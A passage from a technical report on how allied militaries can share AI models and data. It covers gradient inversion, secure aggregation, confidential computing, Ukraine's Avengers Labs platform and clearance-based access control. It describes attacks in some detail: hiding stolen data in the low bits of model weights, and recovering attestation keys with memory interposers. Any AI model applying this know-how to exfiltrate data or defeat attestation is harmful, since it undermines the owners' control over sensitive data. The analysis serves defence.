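after removing duplicates. In other words, it gains if it ends up with more correct examples than before. By this rule A should welcome B's pictures even if 15 per cent have the wrong label, because the other 17,425 are right. The derivation assumes few errors, though, and it looks only at totals. An enemy inside B's network could relabel 200 pictures of one bomber as airliners and barely change either side of the inequality.

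### What an update gives away

B's pictures never leave B, but its update is a calculation made from them, and in the simplest case A can reverse it. Take a single layer that multiplies an input x by weights W and adds a constant bᵢ, called a bias, to each score. Let δᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to score i. The gradients for one training example are then

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

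Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by a single number, δ, which is also that row's entry in the bias gradient. Suppose a three-pixel picture has brightness values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and the model gives the correct type a probability of 0.6. With the standard loss for classifiers, δ for that type is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. B sends the weight gradients −0.32, −0.04 and −0.20 and the bias gradient −0.4. A divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the three brightness values.

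Real updates are harder to reverse. With two pictures in the batch, the division gives a blend of both, and with thousands it gives a blur. The last layer of a deep classifier also takes internal features as input, so dividing there recovers those features, not the pixels. A could still search for pictures that would have produced the update it received. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) cites several attacks in which a malicious server reconstructs training data from updates or tests whether a record was in the training set. B can make such attacks harder by training for longer on larger batches before it sends an update.

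Even with larger batches, A could infer part of B's intelligence collection from 60 numbers, without reconstructing any photographs. For a type missing from B's pictures, δ is the probability the model gave it, which is always positive, so plain training can only push that type's bias down. If the bias for a certain fighter went up, B must have pictures of that fighter.

Federated learning also exposes A's model, because B needs the current weights to train them. A's decision record lets B have the weights only in sealed hardware, so A would have to relax that condition or find a way for B to train inside that hardware.

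### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation merges updates without showing any of them to the server. Before each round, A and B secretly agree on a large random number r for every weight. A sends its update plus r, and B sends its update minus r. Each message looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the two. With more participants, every pair agrees on its own random numbers, which still cancel in the total.

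This works well for a thousand phones, but with two countries it protects their updates only from whoever runs the server. If the merged change to a weight is 0.05 and A contributed 0.02, A can subtract to find that B contributed 0.03, and can do the same for every other weight. With three countries, as in AUKUS, each learns the sum of the other two's updates, and any two can pool their updates to work out the third's. Even the sum may reveal who contributed what. If a joint sonar model suddenly improves on submarines in waters that only one ally patrols, the other partners can tell whose recordings caused the improvement.

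The masks also make it harder to spot a bad contribution. Verma and colleagues propose that a country accept a partner's model only if it scores well on both quality and usefulness, but a country cannot score an update that is masked. In a small coalition whose members mostly trust each other's intentions but not the security of each other's networks, the ability to reject a poisoned update may well matter more than the little secrecy that masking adds.

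However well the masks work, every partner receives the merged model and can attack it like any other model. If A and B fine-tuned a language model together and the model memorised a sentence from one of A's reports, B could extract that sentence by querying the model. Differentially private training by each country would protect single records in the merged model, but not a secret that appears throughout A's data, such as its infrared sensor.

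### Training inside protected hardware

Chen and colleagues, mostly at Nokia Bell Labs, built a system called Citadel++ to hide the data from the model's owner and the model from the data's owners. It relies on trusted execution environments, parts of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's own operator. If A supplied the model and both countries supplied pictures, training would go as follows:

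1. A encrypts its model and training code, each country encrypts its pictures, and they upload everything to ordinary storage.
2. A key service, itself inside protected hardware, checks that the other protected machines are running the agreed software, then gives them the keys.
3. One machine per country decrypts that country's pictures and computes gradients.
4. A "privacy barrier" clips the gradients, adds noise and masks them.
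5. A further machine merges the results and updates the model.

B never holds the weights, which solves the problem with A's decision record. A never sees B's individual updates. The noise is needed because masking alone fails when some participants pool what they know to work out what another contributed.

For allies, the most useful feature of Citadel++ is that data owners do not have to trust the training code. Earlier designs required them to inspect the code first, because it could be written to copy private data into storage or into the model itself. Citadel++ runs the code in a sandbox with no network connection or shared files, and anything leaving the sandbox must pass through the privacy barrier. For one language model, the sandbox and its integrity checks slowed training by 3.6 per cent. The full system ran up to 113 times as fast on graphics processors as earlier private training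 systems, and about as fast as ordinary federated learning.

Chen and colleagues assume that the protected hardware is secure. They mention physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory use, but do not analyse them. The location of the machines therefore matters to B, because A's engineers can put probes on machines in A's data centre.

### Sending code to Ukraine's data

Ukraine runs the most prominent military example of the second arrangement. Its Avengers Labs platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, which are battlefield images with objects such as tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones marked and named. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a detector trained on these frames finds 70 per cent of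 enemy targets in real time. The frames can also expose the people who filmed them. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that such footage could contain highly sensitive information about areas of operations, tactics and targeting.

Ukraine first opened its military data to its own companies for AI training. In January 2026 it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, built on software from the American company Palantir, where developers train interceptor drones to recognise Russian Shahed attack drones in ordinary and thermal images. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian industry could use it, mainly because the data was so sensitive. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real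 Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*.

Ukraine opened its Avengers Labs platform to allies under Resolution No. 310 of 12 March 2026. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a briefing by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, the resolution lets the defence ministry admit companies and foreign defence authorities to train and test models, but forbids direct access that would let them extract, copy or transfer the data. Yurii Myronenko, a ministry official, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code, and the platform runs it on the data. He had earlier told Military Times, for *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026), that the platform follows American NIST security standards and that one of the Big Four consulting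 firms audits it every year. The platform is also separate from DELTA's other databases.

Britain was the first foreign country to join. On 25 September 2026 its defence ministry invited companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. The two ministries planned to admit up to 12 companies. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, each would get access only after Ukraine completed its export-control procedures. Neither government appears to have named the companies it chose.

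Denmark followed on 18 November, when its military AI centre signed an access agreement. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) reports that the Danes may train their own models and use the results to develop defence systems, again without direct access to the data.

### Who keeps the trained weights

Public accounts suggest that the developer owns the models it trains on Ukraine's data. These accounts include the Danish terms and a New York Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. Ukraine charges nothing for the data, but companies must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army, which would make little sense if Ukraine owned the software. The models also have to leave the platform to be useful. Three products that Ukrainian companies made with the platform are already in use at the front.

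None of this settles who owns a British company's weights or where the company may send them. Asters's list of terms that the access agreements must cover includes the territory and length of use, confidentiality, monitoring and liability, but not ownership of the weights. The resolution counts AI models as military goods, which the ministry needs a permit to export, but it is unclear whether each retrained model needs a new permit. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed in August, promises safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports, but it has no legal force and does not mention trained weights.

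Neither Ukraine nor its partners have publicly described a check for leaked data before a model leaves. The only test described in the press accounts measures performance. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, another summary of the New York Times report, says that evaluators count false alarms and missed targets, after which the software can go onto a drone. Ukraine may well run other checks and would have good reason to keep them secret, but the export controls it has described apply to companies at the point of entry.

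### What the weights can carry out

A ban on downloads stops a developer from copying the files, but it does not limit what the developer's code can write into the weights, which are meant to be exported.

Suppose a company trains a network the size of A's classifier, with 25.6 million weights of 32 bits each. Replacing the last 16 bits of a weight changes it by less than 1 per cent, and many models run without those bits. At the end of training, malicious code could overwrite them with 51 megabytes of stolen data, or about 3,400 small pictures compressed to 15 kilobytes each. The model would still pass its accuracy test, and if the code encrypted the pictures first, the altered bits would look as random as the ones they replaced. A model with 7 billion weights has room for over 900,000 such pictures, nearly a fifth of the number of frames in the dataset.

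An enemy could do the same without the company's knowledge by tampering with one of its software libraries, then collecting the weights from a crashed drone. Test results can also leak information. A validation score with six digits can encode about 20 bits, so three or four scores are enough to encode the coordinates of a building that appears in the footage.

Training code that isn't malicious leaks much less, but the model can still memorise unusual frames. Ukraine's delay protects well against the most urgent harm, since a month-old trench position is far less useful than a current one. Anonymising also helps if it covers landmarks in the picture as well as names and coordinates. Neither the delay nor anonymising hides how well Ukraine's thermal cameras work.

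### Checks at the exit

The strictest check is to read the training code, or to let companies adjust only the settings of a training program the ministry wrote. This blocks most of the routes above, but companies regard their code as a trade secret, and a reviewer can miss a well-hidden trick. A barrier like the one in Citadel++ avoids the need for inspection, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

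Ukraine could also round every weight to 8 bits before release, which would erase the digits where a developer would most likely hide data. Rounding takes seconds and barely reduces the accuracy of most image classifiers. A developer who expected the rounding could hide data in the last of the 8 bits instead, which would still hold about 200 small pictures, so the ministry should also add a little random noise. For a model trained on especially sensitive frames, the ministry could use its own code to distil the developer's network into a new one, which would not contain any data hidden in the original's digits. Distillation roughly doubles the computing and may reduce accuracy.

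The next step is to run leak tests such as membership inference. The ministry can also plant a few hundred invented frames in the dataset and measure how much the finished model reveals about them. This lets it estimate how much the model reveals about the real frames without exposing real footage. These tests detect ordinary memorisation but would not find an encrypted payload, so they cannot replace the rounding.

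The simplest protection is to select what data each partner can train on. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* reports that companies get data selected for their needs. A firm that builds Shahed interceptors needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds but none of tanks or trenches, so neither its code nor its weights can leak those pictures. Ukraine can also round test scores, limit the number of runs, and cap model size, since a drone's computer would struggle to run a model with 7 billion weights anyway.

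The main argument against these safeguards is that they slow updates. Russian crews keep adding cages and improvised armour to their vehicles, and a detector trained on last season's tanks may miss this season's. A two-week review of every update would take away some of the advantage Ukraine is trying to share. The ministry can apply rounding, noise and the size cap automatically to every version. It could then reserve the slower tests for a company's first model and any later one that trains on a new kind of data.

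## Choosing how to deliver the model

B and C both want to use A's 60-type classifier, so A has to decide where the weights will be while it runs. A can host the model and send back answers, ship it to the partner inside sealed hardware, compute jointly with the partner on encrypted data, or hand over the weights file.

| Form of delivery | What the partner can learn | What the owner learns about the partner | Works without a network? | Can the owner withdraw access? |
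|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the owner | The answers | Every picture, and when it arrived | No | At once, except for saved answers |
| Sealed hardware at the partner's site | The answers, and the weights if the seal fails | When the machine renews its key | Yes, until the key expires | When the key expires, if the seal has held |
| Computation on encrypted data | The answers | The number and timing of queries | No | At once, except for saved answers |
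| Plain weights | Everything the weights reveal | Nothing | Yes | No. The owner can only stop sending updates |

### Hosted by the owner

If A hosts the model, the weights stay with A, but C has to send A its pictures. A can work out from them where C's cameras are, which aircraft C is following and which ones it has trouble identifying. C can crop the pictures and delete the coordinates and times stored in the files, but it can't hide the pattern of its queries. A burst of queries at three in the morning may be enough for A to infer that an operation has begun.

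C may learn about the model's architecture as well as the names of aircraft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. A can deal with the timing by delaying every answer until a fixed interval has passed.

The link limits what C can do with the model. An uncompressed picture of 150 kilobytes takes about an eighth of a second to send at 10 megabits per second, which is fast enough for an analyst working through a folder of photographs. Live video at 30 frames of that size per second would need 36 megabits per second. An enemy can stop the service by jamming the link, and a government can also stop it, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

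### How sealed hardware works

A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that Citadel++ used for joint training, can also run a finished model. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia's version separates the model's owner, the data's owner and whoever provides the computer. Country B both owns the data and provides the computer, which causes most of the problems described below.

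Delivery would go as follows:

1. A encrypts the weights and sends B the file, which is useless without the key.
2. B's machine starts the protected environment. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with an attestation key, a secret that only a genuine chip should hold. The graphics processor produces a signed report of its own.
3. A's key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. It also checks that the fingerprint matches a program A has approved and that the security updates are current. This exchange is called remote attestation.
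4. If everything matches, A's server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that protected environment can open it.
5. The environment decrypts the weights, runs B's pictures through the model and gives B the answers. B's pictures never go to A.

The approved program matters as much as the chip. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, recommends that the program be audited and able to output only the model's response. If A mistakenly approved a program with a debugging command that prints a weight, that program would still pass attestation.

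Loss of speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without this protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. A language model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four processors and about 3 per cent on eight. Training lost 10 to 13 per cent. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells the technology, but they also report that one common software package lost 35 to 39 per cent as shipped.

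Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication with the graphics processor. Each instruction took 15.7 microseconds to send with protection and 3.45 without. In a test program that sent 181 instructions to produce one token, protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into a single package cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. If A's classifier needs 150 instructions per picture, protection adds about 2 milliseconds without bundling. Video at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so B would not notice the delay.

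Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. Outsiders have trouble checking this, partly because of proprietary components and undocumented functions (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). One publicly known gap is that Protected PCIe mode leaves traffic between graphics processors unencrypted, so a physical attack could expose it. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms this. A's classifier fits on one processor, so this gap would matter only for much larger models.

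### The partner owns the room

Server processors encrypt their memory, so anyone who taps the wires between processor and memory should see only scrambled data. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that still extract secrets: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two at $50 to $1,000.

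Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies a root cause that Battering RAM and TEE.fail share. If the processor writes data m to address a, it stores

c = E_K(a, m)

where K is its encryption key. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext c. An attacker can't read c but can recognise it when it comes round again.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits this by making several addresses lead to the same physical memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only listens, and builds up a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to the data behind them. Both worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the type in current servers. They attacked the attestation key itself:

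1. They changed the operating system, which the machine's operator controls, so that the secret calculation used the memory module with the interposer.
2. To sign a report, the processor first fills a table with intermediate values. They recorded the ciphertext of every entry.
3. The processor then reads entries back in an order that depends on k, a random number it uses for that one signature. By matching each ciphertext to the table, they recovered k a few bits at a time.
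4. From k they calculated the key.

The last step is ordinary algebra. A signature of this kind consists of two numbers, r and s, where s = (h + r·d) / k. Here h is a fingerprint of the signed message and d is the secret key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to get

d = (s·k − h) / r

Once Chuang and colleagues had an Intel attestation key, they could sign a report claiming anything. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while running their own work unprotected. B could do the same to A by taking the attestation key from one machine, running an ordinary unprotected program, and signing a report that A's approved software was running in a sealed environment. A's server would accept the report and send B the decryption key for the weights.

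Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild. This should not reassure A much, because an ally could try the attack in its own workshop and leave nothing for A to find.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, which derive their attestation keys from it. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its built-in security processor, then read the secret through a second flaw in the part that guards the chip's fuses. A could refuse to release keys to Milan, which dates from 2021, but can't know which newer chip will be broken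 next.

AMD and Intel do not dispute the physical attacks, but both consider them out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for this reason. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies had also called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope.

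Their position is reasonable for a commercial cloud, whose customers worry about a dishonest administrator or another tenant and can usually trust the data center's guards. A cannot trust the guards at B's base in the same way, because they work for B, so B's engineers can spend hours alone with the machine if they want to.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the encryption of existing chips with an update. Intel's older design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, which resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server design dropped this variation to protect up to a terabyte. Sakurai concludes that waiting for robust hardware is not realistic as of 2026.

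Sakurai proposes checking who manages the machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages, and the key server checks the certificate along with the attestation report, which adds about 5 milliseconds. This stops an outsider from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. The check assumes that the organisation itself is trustworthy, but B is the party A is worried about, and a certificate from B would prove to A only that B manages the machine.

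A could still borrow the idea by buying the machines itself, recording their identifiers, and releasing keys only to those machines. B could then no longer use a report from another machine it had broken into, and would have to attack one that A supplied, sealed and inspects from time to time. A could also station its own staff beside the machine, but that comes close to hosting the model on B's soil, and B might not want them there.

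### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets A run the model on C's picture without seeing it. In one early scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power w multiplies the number inside by w. Suppose C encrypts two pixels with the values 3 and 5, and A's weights for them are 2 and 4. A calculates

E(3)² × E(5)⁴ = E(3·2 + 5·4) = E(26)

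and sends back the result. C, which alone has the key, decrypts it and gets 26. A has not seen the pixels and C has not seen the weights. A real classifier also has to do things that aren't sums, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and newer schemes approximate these with polynomials. Each multiplication adds noise to the ciphertext, and clearing it away takes much of the computing time.

In multi-party computation, the two sides split each secret into random-looking parts. C might split a pixel value of 5 into 12, which it keeps, and −7, which it sends to A. To multiply the pixel by 3, each side multiplies its own part by 3, and the results, 36 and −21, add up to 15. A's weights are secret too, so real protocols have to multiply two hidden numbers, which requires the two sides to exchange messages at every layer of the network. The fastest protocols usually assume that both sides follow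 the steps, and a partner that doesn't may be able to learn the weights.

Both methods are slow. HyPHEN, a homomorphic system from 2023, took 14.7 seconds on a graphics processor to classify one full-size photograph with a network less than half the size of A's. Cheetah, a two-party system from 2022, ran a network about the size of A's in under two and a half minutes and exchanged 2.3 gigabytes of data per picture. Sending that data over a 10-megabit-per-second link would alone take half an hour. PUMA, from 2023, took about five minutes per token to run a 7-billion-weight language model on three servers, so a report of 700 tokens would take more than two days. Newer systems are faster, but still far slower than running a model without either method, which takes an ordinary graphics processor a few thousandths of a second per picture.

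The answers also leak as much as they would without encryption. C can save them and train an imitation on them, or use them for membership inference. A may be worse off, since it can count C's queries but can't read them to check whether C is probing the model. Returning only the name of the most likely type is also harder, because A must find the highest score without reading any of the scores.

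Encrypted computation doesn't help drones that are out of contact. A could send B encrypted weights for the drone to compute on, but the output would also be encrypted, and the drone would have to contact A to decrypt it.

### Plain weights

A plain file is the simplest form of delivery and the most dependable in battle. It needs no key server, runs on whatever computer the drone carries, and doesn't stop working because a certificate has expired. B's engineers can compress and fix the model themselves, and B can be sure that A is not monitoring its use of the model.

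A can't recall a plain file once B has it. An enemy who picks up a crashed drone can copy the file from its memory in minutes, and B might honestly report the drone as destroyed. B's contractors will probably make copies for testing and backup that nobody remembers to delete. A should therefore assume that its enemies will eventually get the file, and release it only if the tests on the weights would satisfy A in that case.

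### Would B guard the weights as well as A does?

RAND's researchers interviewed security experts from government and industry and defined five levels of protection for the weights of advanced AI models. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
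| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; a watch on all copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, used through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Trusted execution environments that resist physical attack; hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in special tamperproof modules |

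In 2024 RAND judged the fifth level out of reach and noted that confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet protect against physical attack. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was the right next step but thought it was not ready for production. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that it is now fast enough, but the attacks of 2025 show that it is still physically vulnerable.

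A can use the levels to ask B specific questions, such as who can copy the file and how often someone sweeps the room for devices. If A works at level 4 and B at level 3, the weights have only level 3 protection. RAND covers deployment at another organisation's site, but its levels describe a defender protecting its own premises from outsiders and disloyal staff. It warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. If B's government wanted the weights, B's security team would probably help it get them.

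Some of RAND's measures also don't suit a small model, because they were designed for models of a terabyte or more, where a strict limit on outgoing data makes theft very slow. One example for level 3 is a server that can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, A's 102-megabyte classifier could be copied out in under 11 days, or in 32 hours if compressed to 4 bits per weight. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if small models gain dangerous capabilities, and a military classifier is already small and sensitive. For A, keeping the file away from people and programs that could copy it matters much more than limiting outgoing data.

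Sealing the weights does not protect A's know-how either. In RAND's later report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. These are found in code, documents and people's heads, and some are short enough to explain in a casual conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. A's engineers will visit B to install the machines and will naturally talk to B's engineers about why the classifier performs poorly in haze. If A has found a better way to train on blurred pictures, B could learn it from that conversation and use it in every model it builds afterwards, provided it has the data and staff.

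The RAND team's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. For A, this means sending installers who know the hardware but not the training method, and agreeing beforehand which questions they may answer. An organisation can reasonably protect its weights and its insights at different levels. A's classifier probably uses mostly published methods, so it may have few secret techniques.

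### NATO's cloud from Google

NATO has a working example of a supplier's software on a customer's guarded site. In November 2025, its communications agency ordered Google Distributed Cloud to run AI and data analysis on classified material. The system serves the alliance's joint analysis and training centre with Ukraine, in Bydgoszcz, Poland. It is a set of computers that can run in the customer's own building with no connection to Google or the internet.

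The companies call such a system "sovereign", meaning that the customer controls its data and the machines. This protects NATO from Google, but A needs to protect its model from the customer, as does Google if it places its own models there. The product can run Google's Gemini language models, whose weights Google does not publish. In April 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that Gemini would run on these systems with Nvidia's confidential computing, which they said would protect both the customer's prompts and the model.

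The announcement of the NATO contract covered where NATO's data would stay, but not how the system would keep any model's weights from NATO's staff, who would hold the keys, or what would happen to the models when the contract ended. If Google relies on Nvidia's design, it depends on NATO's own guards for physical protection against an interposer. Google may accept that because it trusts NATO and can sue if something goes wrong. A can trust B in the same way, but would find it harder to sue B if B left the alliance.

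### Taking access back

When A hosts the model, it can close C's accounts in a minute. With sealed hardware, A can lease the key to the machine. The machine must attest again before the lease expires, and it erases the key if A refuses to renew. A can also remove individual machines from its list, and Sakurai points out that an organisation can revoke its own certificates faster than a chip manufacturer can.

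The length of the lease determines both how long B can keep working through a network failure and how long a hostile B can keep using the model after A has decided to stop renewing it. A seven-day lease allows up to seven days of each, and shortening it reduces both. A completely isolated system like NATO's would need somebody to carry in each renewal by hand.

An expiring key also depends on a clock that B can't turn back. A could instead let each key work for a set number of pictures, say 100,000, but then B must not be able to reset the counter. Chuang and colleagues note that server designs dropped an earlier protection against replay, in which an attacker restores old contents of memory, so an operator with the right equipment might be able to reset it. Expiry doesn't help if B has already extracted the weights.

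Refusing updates works with any form of delivery, including plain weights, but it takes effect slowly. Air forces keep their aircraft for decades, so a classifier that recognises 60 types will still recognise most of them long after A and B have fallen out.

A former partner also keeps the model's answers it saved, any imitation model it trained on them, the documentation, and the briefing on the model's weaknesses. If C sent its pictures to A for six months, A also keeps a detailed record of C's operation. Before sending the first picture, C would be wise to get A's written promise to delete that record.

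### What to give B and C

B needs the classifier to run on drones that lose their links, which rules out hosting and encrypted computation. The decision record lets B have the weights only in sealed hardware. The servers that Asad and Grunseid tested are far too big for a drone, and the drone's small computer may have no protected environment for its graphics processor. A would have to rely on encrypted storage, the sort of tamper-resistant case that arms exporters already use, and a chip that starts only software A has signed.

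A could supply B's airbase with a server that holds the lease and gives each drone a key for a single flight. The drone would keep its key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, so a drone that breaks up on impact would leave the enemy only an encrypted file. A drone that lands intact with its battery working is more dangerous because it still has its key, so it should erase the key once it has been out of contact for longer than the planned flight. A lease of about seven days seems a fair starting point for the airbase, since the base should have a working link most of the time even if the drones don't.

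The seal will probably fail eventually, so A should give B nothing that it could not accept losing. Sealing is still worthwhile because it defeats an enemy who has a wrecked drone but little time, and it prevents casual copying by B's contractors. It also means that B can't get at the weights without deliberately breaking its agreement, which an ally may hesitate to do even when nobody is watching. If B's commanders find that expired keys are grounding drones during a battle, A should lengthen the lease before it considers handing over plain weights.

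C should query the model on A's servers, as it asked to. C's best objection is that A will see its pictures. A can partly address this by running the classifier in a trusted execution environment on its servers. C's computers would check the attestation report, then encrypt each picture so that only the protected environment could decrypt it. Software that both sides have inspected could count the queries inside that environment and alert A when their pattern looked like an attempt to copy the model.

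This time A owns the room, so C would have to trust A not to fit an interposer. If C won't, they could put the machine in the data centre of a third country that both trust. C will also want protection against being cut off mid-operation. A can promise notice, but not that the link will stay up or that its own government will never intervene, so C should keep the classifier it used before.

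## Separating users by clearance

C's officers will query the 60-type release version on A's servers, but A's own analysts need all 70 types. A's language model raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose officers from all three countries ask it questions at a joint headquarters. Of the 10,000 intelligence reports it should draw on, 6,000 are marked for A only, 3,000 for A and B, and 1,000 for A, B and C. An officer from B should get answers that use the 4,000 reports B is cleared to see and contain nothing from the other 6,000.

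### Labels and rules

Computer systems mostly decide who may open a file in one of two ways. Under role-based access control, permissions belong to a job, such as watch officer, and people gain or lose them when they take or leave that job. Under attribute-based access control, software applies a rule to facts about the user, the file and the circumstances. The rule might let an officer from C open a report if the marking includes C, the officer has a SECRET clearance and the operation is still running. Coalitions tend to prefer attribute-based control because armies define jobs differently and nationality matters a lot. Addad and colleagues recommend both methods for controlling who can reach training data.

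Attribute rules need labels that software can read. NATO's standard format, STANAG 4774, has separate fields for the security policy, the classification level and further categories, such as the countries that may receive the file. Its companion, STANAG 4778, specifies how to attach the label to the data. If the attachment includes a digital signature, editing the report or swapping its label will invalidate the signature. A can label a weights file in the same way, but neither standard has a way to label what one report contributed to the weights.

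David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the classic label rules for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Each label combines a level with a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. A user may read a file only if the user's label dominates the file's, so nobody can read above their clearance. A program that has read a secret file may write only to files whose labels dominate that file's label. Otherwise it could copy the secret into a file that uncleared people can read.

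An uncleared user might still learn something from a side effect, such as a search that takes longer when a secret file exists. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter aim, non-interference, under which secret inputs must not change anything an uncleared user sees. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted it to trained models. Let a be the set of compartments a user may access, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical in those compartments but may differ everywhere else. Then for every query x,

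P(answer | D, a, x) = P(answer | D′, a, x)

A could replace all 6,000 of its own reports with unrelated text without changing the probability of any answer B's officers might get. In differential privacy terms, ε is 0 for everything an officer may not see, while the permitted reports have their full effect on the answers.

### Why ordinary weights break the rules

Any weight may depend on any report, so training has in effect written all the reports into one file. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, the file's label must dominate all of theirs. For release markings, this gives the same result as the inheritance rule:

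{A} ∩ {A, B} ∩ {A, B, C} = {A}

Every answer is computed from weights that A's own reports have changed, so it carries the same restriction as the weights, and only A's staff may read it. An officer from C may not read the answer even if the question is about an event that appears only in a report marked for all three countries.

| Reports used in training | Number | Who may read the answers |
|---|---|---|
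| All | 10,000 | A |
| Those marked for A and B, or for all three | 4,000 | A, B |
| Those marked for all three | 1,000 | A, B, C |

Relaxing the rule for C's use of the classifier was reasonable because each answer is one name from a short list. A language model's answer can run to hundreds of words and might repeat a passage from a report, so an exception is much harder to justify.

### A separate model for each group

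The simplest remedy is to train the three models in the table and send each officer's question to the right one. C's model has never processed a report that C may not see, so it cannot leak one. The three models train on 15,000 reports between them instead of 10,000, which takes a little over an hour per pass on a single processor. At 16 bits per weight, each model fills 14 gigabytes.

If access depends only on nationality, A and ten partners need at most eleven models, one for each country's staff. But officers from several countries may read the same screen, and everyone present must then be allowed to see the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue for rules that take account of all the participants. Ten partners can form 1,023 groups around A's screen, and each group could need its own model. Need-to-know compartments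 also multiply the models. Tiwari and colleagues point out that m compartments can require up to 2^m models, so five compartments could require up to 32 for each country. Most combinations will never occur, but A has to retrain every affected model whenever a report changes.

*DOMBA* (2024) reports that training a separate language model for each access level can also make the models substantially less useful, because each level has little data. C's model would learn from only a tenth of A's reports. DOMBA's own method combines two models trained on different levels and favours words to which both assign a high probability, so the combined model seldom reveals a fact that only one of them has learned. This might be enough for mildly sensitive material, but it does not achieve non-interference.

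Separate models are the best choice for the aircraft classifier because A needs only two, the 70-type model for its own analysts and the release version for everyone else, and both are quick to train.

### Modules switched on by permission

With more compartments, A could keep one shared model and add a small module for each compartment. The design of Tiwari and colleagues works as follows:

1. The owner starts from a public language model and freezes its weights.
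2. It trains a module for each compartment, using only that compartment's data.
3. When a user asks a question, software looks up the user's permissions and rules out all the other modules.
4. It compares the question with a numerical summary of each permitted compartment and picks the closest few, normally three.
5. It runs those modules and averages their predictions, with more weight on the ones that have predicted the text well so far.

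The system has to check a user's permissions before it chooses modules. In many modular models, the router, which picks the modules, is trained on all the data at once, so its choices can reveal something about compartments the user is not cleared to see.

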